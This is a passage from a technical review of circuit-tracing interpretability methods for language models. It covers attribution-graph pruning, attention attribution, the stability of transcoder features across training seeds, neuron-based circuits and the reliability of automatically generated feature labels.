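The edges into a feature are therefore an exact breakdown of its input in the local replacement model. Embedding and error nodes have similar edges to later nodes, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so if a feature gets most of its input from them, the graph can't trace most of that input further back.

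Ameisen and colleagues split an edge's weight into a contribution that travels only along the residual stream, which is the same on every prompt, and a contribution that passes through attention heads, which depends on where the heads attend. The same two features can therefore be strongly connected in one graph and weakly connected in another, even if their activations are the same in both.

### Influence and pruning

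Looking only at direct edges to the output can miss important features, because many features act through others. Suppose feature P has activation 4 and feature Q has activation 2, and each connects to feature R with a weight of 0.5. The edges into R are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 2 × 0.5 = 1, so R's input is 3. R then contributes 3 to the logit of the predicted token, and P contributes another 1 directly.

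The software converts each edge into a share of its target's total input. R supplies 3/4 of the logit's input and P supplies 1/4, while P supplies 2/3 of R's input and Q supplies 1/3. A feature's influence on the logit is the sum over all paths, with the shares along each path multiplied together:

- P: 0.25 + (2/3 × 0.75) = 0.75
- Q: 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25
- R: 0.75

P is as influential as R, although its direct edge to the logit is a third as large. The three numbers add up to more than 1 because P's influence through R counts towards both P and R.

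For a full graph, let $A$ now be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Its square $A^2$ contains the two-step paths, its cube the three-step paths, and so on. The influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the graph has several output nodes, the software averages the influence on them, weighted by each token's probability. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did.

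The shares use absolute values, so an input of −1 counts as much as an input of +1. Influence therefore measures only how much a node matters, and a researcher has to check the edges to see whether the node promotes or suppresses the output.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the software prunes it in two stages. It first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest until they account for about 80 per cent of the total. It then recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes, scores each edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98 per cent of the total score. In the example, the first stage would keep P and R, which hold 1.5 of the total influence of 1.75, and remove Q, so R would seem to depend on P alone.

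Pruning with the default thresholds typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. Stricter or looser thresholds give noticeably different graphs.

### What people still did by hand

Tracing and pruning need no human judgement once someone has chosen a prompt, an output and the thresholds. In 2025, people did most of the remaining work. A pruned graph often had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and its features were identified by index numbers instead of the descriptive names readers need.

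Ameisen and colleagues labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them most and the tokens they promoted. For the more abstract features in the middle layers, they also looked at each feature's neighbours in the graph. They sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

Ameisen and colleagues then grouped features into supernodes. One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features on "Digital" responded to the word in different cases and contexts. They grouped these into one supernode because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym and all three features fed the same later features. The same grouping might make no sense on a prompt about digital cameras. They tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or their connections,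 but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

Finally, they chose which parts of the graph to test by intervention, how strongly to change the features and over which layers, all of which affect the outcome. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the model's answer, so they set them to negative multiples of their original values. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

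Some of these tests are almost certain to pass. With attention patterns frozen, suppressing a feature almost always weakens the features it feeds directly, because the edge already describes that linear effect. If the graph has P feeding Q and Q feeding R, a researcher who suppresses P learns more from the effect on R than from the effect on Q.

Two researchers who start from the same graph can therefore publish different diagrams of it, even though the full graph, with its unlabelled nodes and numerical edges, is identical for both.

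### Adding attention

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph can't show because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

On some prompts this omits the most important step. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows features for "Sally" leading to the output "Sally", but not why the model attended to the earlier "Sally". Researchers had explained this kind of copying in much smaller models in 2021, with the induction heads described earlier, so on such prompts the hand-built circuit contained more of the mechanism than an attribution graph made four years later.

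Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied the missing part. A head decides how much to attend from one position to another by computing a score, $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that attends (the query) and $x_k$ is the stream at the position it might attend to (the key). If each stream is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and vectors $v_i$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

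$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j,$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. A large positive term means that this combination of features draws the head's attention to that position.

To connect the scores to the graph, the researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. With transcoders this is impractical, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, head $h$ contributes

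$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \times \mathrm{attention}_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $O_h V_h$ is the matrix that determines what the head writes and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the two token positions. The price is that these graphs no longer have transcoders to bridge the MLPs. Effects through an MLP are not linear any more, and an edge may describe only what happens very close to the prompt in question.

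On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that brought "Sally" forward attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues kept selected heads from detecting the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

They also studied a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The earlier graph had shown only that the model answered "B" because of the token "B". With the new analysis, they found heads that attend to options carrying "correct answer" features. They couldn't fully explain how the model had recognised the correct date, because error nodes hid inputs from other tokens. Positions also compete for a head's attention. The terms explain one position's score, but researchers still have to check by hand why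 the other positions received less attention.

A hundred features at each of two token positions form 10,000 possible pairs. One way to simplify the analysis is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Across ten pruned graphs, explaining 90 per cent of the attention effects then required 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2.

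Lorsa, the method in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), also replaces the attention layers, using a larger set of learned sparse attention units. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, about half of these units came from a single original head and the rest combined several. Kamath and colleagues name the original heads in their graphs, so researchers can compare the graphs directly with hand-built circuits. That comparison is straightforward for only about half of the Lorsa units.

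### Open tools and the cost of a graph

Anthropic's own software and transcoders were not public, and other researchers could not trace Haiku. In May 2025 the company released circuit-tracer, written by participants in its fellowship programme, for models that anyone can download. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) named two supported models, each with 1 or 2 billion parameters. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, in the public index of Python software, now lists a wider range:

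| Model family | Parameters | Transcoders available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, lets people run circuit-tracer without writing code. It adds feature labels written by language models, and users can save and share their graphs. In the same 2025 report that compared the types of transcoder, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen said that users had made more than 7,000 graphs there. Since April 2026, the site has also been able to make graphs with Lorsa units for a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

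If a model has no transcoders, someone has to train them. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide open software that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes the results to circuit-tracer. They trained one with about a million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Compression reduced the storage for the model's recorded activity from about 20 terabytes to 4. Their graphs still treat attention as fixed.

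Once the transcoder exists, each graph takes little compute by comparison. The software makes one backward pass through the model for each target node, which gives all of that node's incoming edges. By default, circuit-tracer traces at most 7,500 features in batches of 256, or about 30 batches. The time per graph depends on the model, the chip and the length of the prompt, since longer prompts activate more features. A free online GPU is enough for Gemma 2. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that all its experiments, on Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, took about one day on a single H200 chip.

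The amount of computation required still limits systematic studies. Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 prompts for this reason, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes scoring 100 prompts as a substantial evaluation. A research group can compute thousands of graphs, but labelling and grouping them as Ameisen and colleagues did would take far longer.

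## When can two attribution graphs be compared?

Labelling is slow, but some comparisons don't need labels. Within one dictionary, a layer and an index number identify each feature and refer to the same encoder and decoder vectors on every prompt. If feature 4,021 of layer 12 appears in a graph about Dallas and in another about Oakland, the two graphs share that feature, whatever its label. Software can match all the nodes and edges of two graphs this way, exactly and with very little computation.

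The dictionary works as a coordinate system, so a feature's index number has meaning only within its dictionary. In the formula for an edge, the matrix $J$ comes from the model and the prompt, while the encoder and decoder vectors come from the dictionary. If someone trains a second dictionary for the same model, $J$ stays the same, but every edge connects different vectors, and feature 4,021 of layer 12 is probably unrelated to the feature with that number in the first dictionary. Between two models, even $J$ may have no counterpart, because their layers can differ in number and size.

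Exact matching can miss a step that two graphs share, even when both use the same dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during". Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence that two graphs differ, although a match is good evidence that they have something in common.

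### How pruning changes the comparison

Two graphs of the same prompt can differ only because someone chose other settings. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of one acronym prompt at four thresholds for the share of total influence to keep:

| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

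The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors. If two researchers computed this same graph but one published it at the highest threshold and the other at the lowest, their published versions would differ by 209 nodes.

Using the same pruning threshold for every graph doesn't fully solve the problem. A feature with the same influence on two prompts may stay in the graph for one where few nodes matter but be pruned from the graph for the other, where influence is spread more widely. Before concluding that a feature is missing from a graph, a researcher has to look for it in the unpruned version.

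Whether two graphs can be compared also depends on the type of transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders collapse chains such as the seven Copenhagen features, so the number of steps in a path means something different than it does with per-layer transcoders. The longer chains in per-layer graphs are also easier to break, because researchers can't trace a path back past a missing feature.

One response is to prune the same graph many times and keep what always survives. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for the smallest Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models, varying one threshold for nodes and another for edges. With $B$ combinations of thresholds, the stability score of an edge $e$ is

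$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of prunings that keep } e}{B}.$$

Edges that survive every pruning have a score of 1 and form the core, or consensus circuit. Those that survive at least half, but not all, count as contingent, and the rest count as noise.

If each combination of thresholds is stricter than the last for both nodes and edges, the strictest pruning is contained in all the others, and the consensus is just that pruning. Parekh therefore made some combinations stricter on one threshold but looser on the other. One keeps few nodes but many edges (a node threshold of 0.6 and an edge threshold of 0.99), and another keeps more nodes but fewer edges (0.9 and 0.95). With nine such combinations, two prunings of the same graph shared on average only about a third of their combined edges.

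Parekh reports that consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of all prunings. With nine crossed combinations, they still held 81 per cent of the full graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89 per cent in Llama. The reduction in size is less impressive than it sounds, because Parekh's detailed breakdown, in which 625 core edges make up 2.5 per cent of the union, comes from three nested combinations, so the consensus is just the strictest pruning.

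The patching test gives better support. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with their values from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. Oddly, the nodes of similar influence did worse than the random ones. Patching every node in the union moved the output by 34.2, so the consensus nodes produced 57 per cent of that effect.

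A core edge is robust to the choice of pruning thresholds, but it may not be robust to any other change, because all the prunings start from a single graph, built with one transcoder for one prompt. Parekh also used only short factual prompts.

### Features near the cutoff

Some features are missing from a graph before anyone prunes it. Many dictionaries use TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ highest positive scores the encoder gives to features and sets all other activations to zero. One public sparse autoencoder for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model keeps 16 of its 32,768 features at each token. The feature in 17th place has no node, even if its score is almost as high as the 16th.

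Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much depends on this cutoff in five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, each pair covering two successive layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one active feature in the earlier layer to zero changed which features were active in the later layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When it did, the features that became active or inactive made up 73 to 84 per cent of the total change in activations, measured by squared size.

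An attribution graph misses these jumps because it predicts changes only in features that were already active. Suppose $k$ is 2, three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, and removing an earlier feature lowers the second score by 0.2. The graph predicts that the second feature's activation will fall from 3.0 to 2.8. But the third feature now ranks above it, so the second feature's activation falls to 0 and the third's jumps from 0 to 2.9.

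Li calls a feature's distance from the cutoff its margin. If $p_j$ is the feature's score and $\theta_k$ is the $k$th highest score at that token, the margin is

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1}, 0) & \text{if the feature is active,} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k, 0) & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the margins are 2.1, 0.1 and −0.1, so a small change is enough to swap the last two features. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes $\widehat{\Delta p}$ to the scores of all features and then selects again:

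$$\hat{z}_{\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat{z}_{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p}).$$

Here $z$ holds the activations before the intervention, and $P$ discards the changes to inactive features.

Li scored each prediction by its error relative to the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. On one pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. The other four public pairs gave similar results. The margin graph's advantage disappeared when Li removed all 16 active features at once. The errors were then 0.631 for the standard graph and 0.670 for the margin graph.

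On a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075, because their features fall gradually to zero instead of dropping there from a high value. The JumpReLU transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used also have thresholds at which activations jump. Li's definition of a margin applies to these transcoders, but the measurements did not include them.

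Predicting the features better did not help predict what the model would do. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model and measured how the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject changed. Over 4,893 interventions, the margin graph's predictions were off by 0.285 logits on average and the standard graph's by 0.146. Predicting no change would have been off by 0.237, which is less than the margin graph's error.

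The reconstruction error explains this result. When two features swap places at the cutoff, the dictionary's description of the model's state changes abruptly, although the state itself may hardly have changed. The entering and leaving features typically implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one. In the model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed. Li tested only one task and one pair of autoencoders, but the result is a reason for caution when two graphs have different active features, since the dictionary may have switched between two descriptions of nearly the same state.

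### What survives a second training run

Dictionary training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, trained identically except for their seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Such studies usually count two features as the same if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

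The share of stable features depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary. Lim and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M with three seeds each. With 64 features active at a time, about 64 per cent of features reappeared in both of the other runs. With 128 active, the figure was 56 per cent, and with 256 it was 3 per cent. Most features in the 256-active runs were almost never active, but only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable.

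Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. A feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than removing the stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to make up for their being active less often.

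Together, however, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't just noise. Each run divided that subspace into features differently. One dictionary might therefore use three features to represent part of a computation that another represents with two quite different ones, and matching features one to one would miss the correspondence.

Li tried translating whole graphs instead. In matrix form, the weights between the features of two layers are $W = EJD$, where $D$ contains the decoder vectors of the earlier layer and $E$ the encoder vectors of the later one. Suppose that combinations of dictionary B's vectors can reproduce those of dictionary A, so that $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$. Then

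$$W_A = E_A J D_A = N (E_B J D_B) M = N W_B M,$$

and the matrices $M$ and $N$ convert one graph into the other exactly. With real dictionaries the fit is only approximate. Between autoencoders trained with different seeds, the translation reproduced 57 per cent of the full set of weights (again by squared size), compared with 22 per cent for one-to-one matching. Only about a fifth of the decoder vectors had a single counterpart that fitted well enough by itself.

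Attribution graphs are harder to translate because they normally contain only active features. Li could reproduce 85 per cent of the connections between A's active features using all of B's features, but 47 per cent using only B's active ones. Adding back the tenth of B's inactive features closest to the activation cutoff recovered 73 per cent of this drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 per cent. The drop was almost as large even between two training runs that started from the same values and saw the data in a different order. A public collection of graphs that stores only active features therefore leaves out much of what a later translation would need.

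Some researchers try to make the dictionaries themselves more reproducible. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should routinely measure consistency between runs, because cumulative progress depends on it. With suitable design choices, their TopK autoencoders reached a consistency score of 0.80, based on the correlation between matched features. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to training the encoder and decoder independently, and reports better agreement between runs when training keeps the two aligned. It also warns that another method appeared stable because every run began with the same starting values. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an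 ordinary one.

Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know from a single run which features are likely to reappear in other runs. Lim and colleagues predicted this from six simple statistics. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary resembled it. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. A graph could show a predicted stability score on each node, so readers would know which features another dictionary would probably lack.

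These studies all used sparse autoencoders, and the transcoders behind most attribution graphs may be less stable. For *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and counted a feature as matched only if both its encoder and decoder vectors were similar. The second seed reproduced 9,800 of about 32,000 features (roughly 30 per cent) in the smaller transcoders, but only 22,000 of a million (about 2 per cent) in the larger ones. Ameisen and colleagues had found that larger dictionaries give more complete graphs, so a research group may have to choose between covering more of the computation and using features that others would also find.

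### Neurons as fixed coordinates

Most of the features that returned in the smaller transcoders, and about half of those in the largest, closely matched individual neurons of the original model. It is therefore unclear whether attribution graphs need a learned dictionary. Neurons require no further training, and everyone who downloads a model gets the same ones. The full set of neurons also reproduces the MLP's output exactly, so the graph has no reconstruction error to represent.

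Circuits made of neurons may be small enough to read, although the usual objection is that they would be too large and that neurons mix concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons measured MLPs in the wrong place, at the output, after the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves, between the two matrices, made circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects, and removing those neurons nearly eliminated the preference.

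Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of this model. Their software found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups with the same roles that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of the capital.

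Two groups found similar steps in different models with different units, which is encouraging for accumulating findings. But the match depends on descriptions of what the parts do, and Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand when the earlier circuit was already known. They also say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the company Goodfire, found more evidence that neurons are readable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. When they grouped each neuron's strong activations by the computation those activations contributed to, most neurons had either a single role or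 one that mattered far more than the others. Written descriptions could be used to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text is an easy contrast.

The main evidence against neurons is still the 2025 comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, in which transcoders also had the more interpretable units. Arora and colleagues object that it left out the simplest alternative, which is to trace effects through all the neurons instead of only the strongly active ones. The later result in favour of neurons depends on a linear correction that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for the combined output of the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Without it, those neurons did poorly, and even with it, they reconstructed the MLP's output less well than transcoders did. Having to train a correction removes part of the appeal of using neurons, but the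 correction doesn't change which neuron is which.

Transcoders also represent some specific concepts that neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. In 75.6 per cent of cases, the best transcoder feature for a phrase was most active on that phrase, which was almost never true of neurons. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings each were active in one layer, where a transcoder had features specifically for red. Finding the same neuron in two graphs is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, since the neuron may be doing different things in each. Features have the opposite problem, because one role can be divided among many of them, as happened with "during".

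Neurons can still help researchers who prefer features, as a fixed reference for comparing dictionaries. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features closely matching these neurons in three publicly available transcoders, and removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. This kind of link works best in the last third of the layers, where features that closely match neurons made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders they tested. The share was much lower in the early layers.

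Graphs can be compared neuron by neuron only within one model. The "say a capital" neuron that Arora and colleagues studied is number 8,079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, but that number doesn't identify a corresponding neuron in Qwen or Gemma. To compare graphs across models, researchers have to compare what the units do, usually by relying on labels that describe it.

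## How accurate are automatic feature labels, and what do their errors do to comparisons?

A feature label is a short description, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", of what a feature responds to or promotes. Nobody can write labels by hand for dictionaries with millions of features, so language models write most of them. Researchers use these labels to understand a graph, and often to decide whether a step in one model has a counterpart in another. Wrong labels can lead them to find differences that don't exist or miss real ones.

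### How a language model writes and scores labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to sparse autoencoders. Their software works in three steps:

1. It runs the model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active.
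2. For each feature, it picks 40 short passages in which the feature is active, marks the active tokens, and notes how strongly the feature responded to each.
3. It gives the passages to another language model, the labeller, and asks for a short description of what they have in common.

Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

The passages show what activates a feature but not what it does next. To find the tokens a feature promotes, researchers multiply its decoder vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the labeller sees the highest-scoring tokens and sometimes the lowest. Both kinds of evidence matter in the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). One feature is active on mentions of Texas and promotes "Texas", "TX" and "Texan", so its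 label is "Texas". Another is active on small words such as "in" and "from" when a place name follows. It promotes tokens such as "Washington" and "Beijing", so "say capital city" is a better label than "prepositions", which the passages alone might suggest.

Researchers score a label by testing whether someone with only the label could predict when the feature is active. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues used, a language model reads the label and some text and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection scoring, which is simpler, the scorer reads the label and a mixture of passages and picks out those that activate the feature. A variant called fuzzing marks tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

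Simulation uses at least five times as much computation as detection or fuzzing, so large projects usually choose one of those two. Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. On either test, the scorer was right about three quarters of the time with a typical label and half the time with a random one. They also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

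The same label can score well on one test and poorly on another. One feature's label described verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could match a marked "is" to the description, but only 0.43 on detection, because nearly every passage contains such a verb and the label doesn't specify which ones count.

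### How often labels are wrong

A label with a high simulation score can still be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, as only 0.6 per cent of labels did. They wrote new sentences containing words that fitted each label, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the words that fitted its label, and 50 per cent of the words that activated it fitted the label. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday. Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores were no more accurate.

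Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can score so well. Each simulation score came from ten passages, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that it appears in any of the five random passages, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

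Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels helped find neurons that affect the model's answers. They gave GPT-2 XL tasks such as naming the capital of a country, and replaced the values of selected neurons with their values from another prompt. If neurons with labels about places encoded the country, replacing their values should have changed the answer to the other country's capital. In most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose measured activity followed the concept did much better, although it still took hundreds of them to change the answers.

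Those labels date from 2023 and describe neurons, which often mix concepts. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for sparse autoencoder features score significantly higher than labels for neurons, but more recent studies still find many errors. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers checked labels for one Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 16,384 features. Each researcher reached a final verdict on about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. By this method, 45 to 51 per cent of features had good labels. Most of the others were active in passages with no discernible common pattern, so a better labeller wouldn't have helped. These percentages are rough, since the classifier's verdicts agreed poorly with a more careful review of 233 features. That review gives clearer evidence that scores can be misleading. When Kim and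 colleagues replaced human judgement with score thresholds, 58 per cent of the patternless features in the review passed as well explained.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result from an informal check. The check used language models to turn labels into exact search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' real activations. About half of the labels were nearly perfect. The rest covered the cases where their features were active but also, to varying degrees, cases where they weren't.

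Attribution graphs contain only the features that matter most on a prompt, so average label accuracy over a whole dictionary could be misleading. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested two autoencoders chosen because they showed this problem. Labels did 9.5 and 11.8 percentage points worse on the quarter of features that dominate the representation than on the rest. A standard yes-or-no test of the same features showed almost no difference. The features that dominate a representation aren't necessarily the ones with the most influence in a graph, so how much worse the labels in graphs are remains uncertain.

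Patel and colleagues measured label accuracy in graphs directly. They showed a language model the evidence for one feature and ten labels from the same graph, one of which was the feature's own. The model picked the right label 79.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In the reverse test, it had to find the five passages out of ten that activated a given feature, and 85.4 per cent of its choices were right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Choosing the best of ten labels is fairly easy, however, because the model can pick a vague label correctly if the other nine are about something else.

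Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable, but other comparisons favour people less. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as human ones. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared human and automatic descriptions of eight groups of neurons in Llama's version of the Dallas circuit. Human and automatic descriptions predicted which words in the prompt drove each group about equally well (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77), but the automatic ones better predicted the group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The automatic descriptions had an advantage, though, because the software generated several for each group and kept the one that scored best on this same measure.

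Ameisen and colleagues also found that imperfect labels can still reveal structure. This is partly because a graph's nodes and edges don't depend on the labels, and partly because several features often play the same role. If each of five labels in a group has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least three are right. A reader can then ignore a label that doesn't fit the others.

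### What kinds of mistake labellers make

Many labels are too broad. On Neuronpedia, one feature had a label about web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) generated texts from that label, and none of them activated the feature, which responds specifically to the programming language Dart. Scores often miss such errors because the passages that would expose them are rare. If a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the test data contain "Tom" nowhere else, the label "Tom" gets a perfect score.

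A label is too narrow if it describes only some of the things that activate a feature. The neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" in the study by Huang and colleagues was also active in a sentence about revamping a website. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a purity score, which is low if unrelated text also produces strong activations. In its sample of Llama 3.1 8B neurons, whose labels came from a labeller trained to get high simulation scores, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had slightly lower purity than the sample as a whole.

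Labels can also describe only a feature's strongest activations, because many labellers are shown nothing else. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a labeller shown a feature's top passages described it as "the concept of a buffer". When shown passages from the whole range of activations, the labeller also identified "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the wider range produced a vague description of prepositions and articles, with a detection score of 0.54 instead of 0.89. A label based on the strongest activations is least reliable when the feature is only weakly active, as it may be in an attribution graph.

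A label that accurately describes a feature's inputs may say nothing about what the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Neither half of that description is enough by itself. They compared input and output labels for 100 features of Gemma 2, using only labels that had passed a test of accuracy:

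| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

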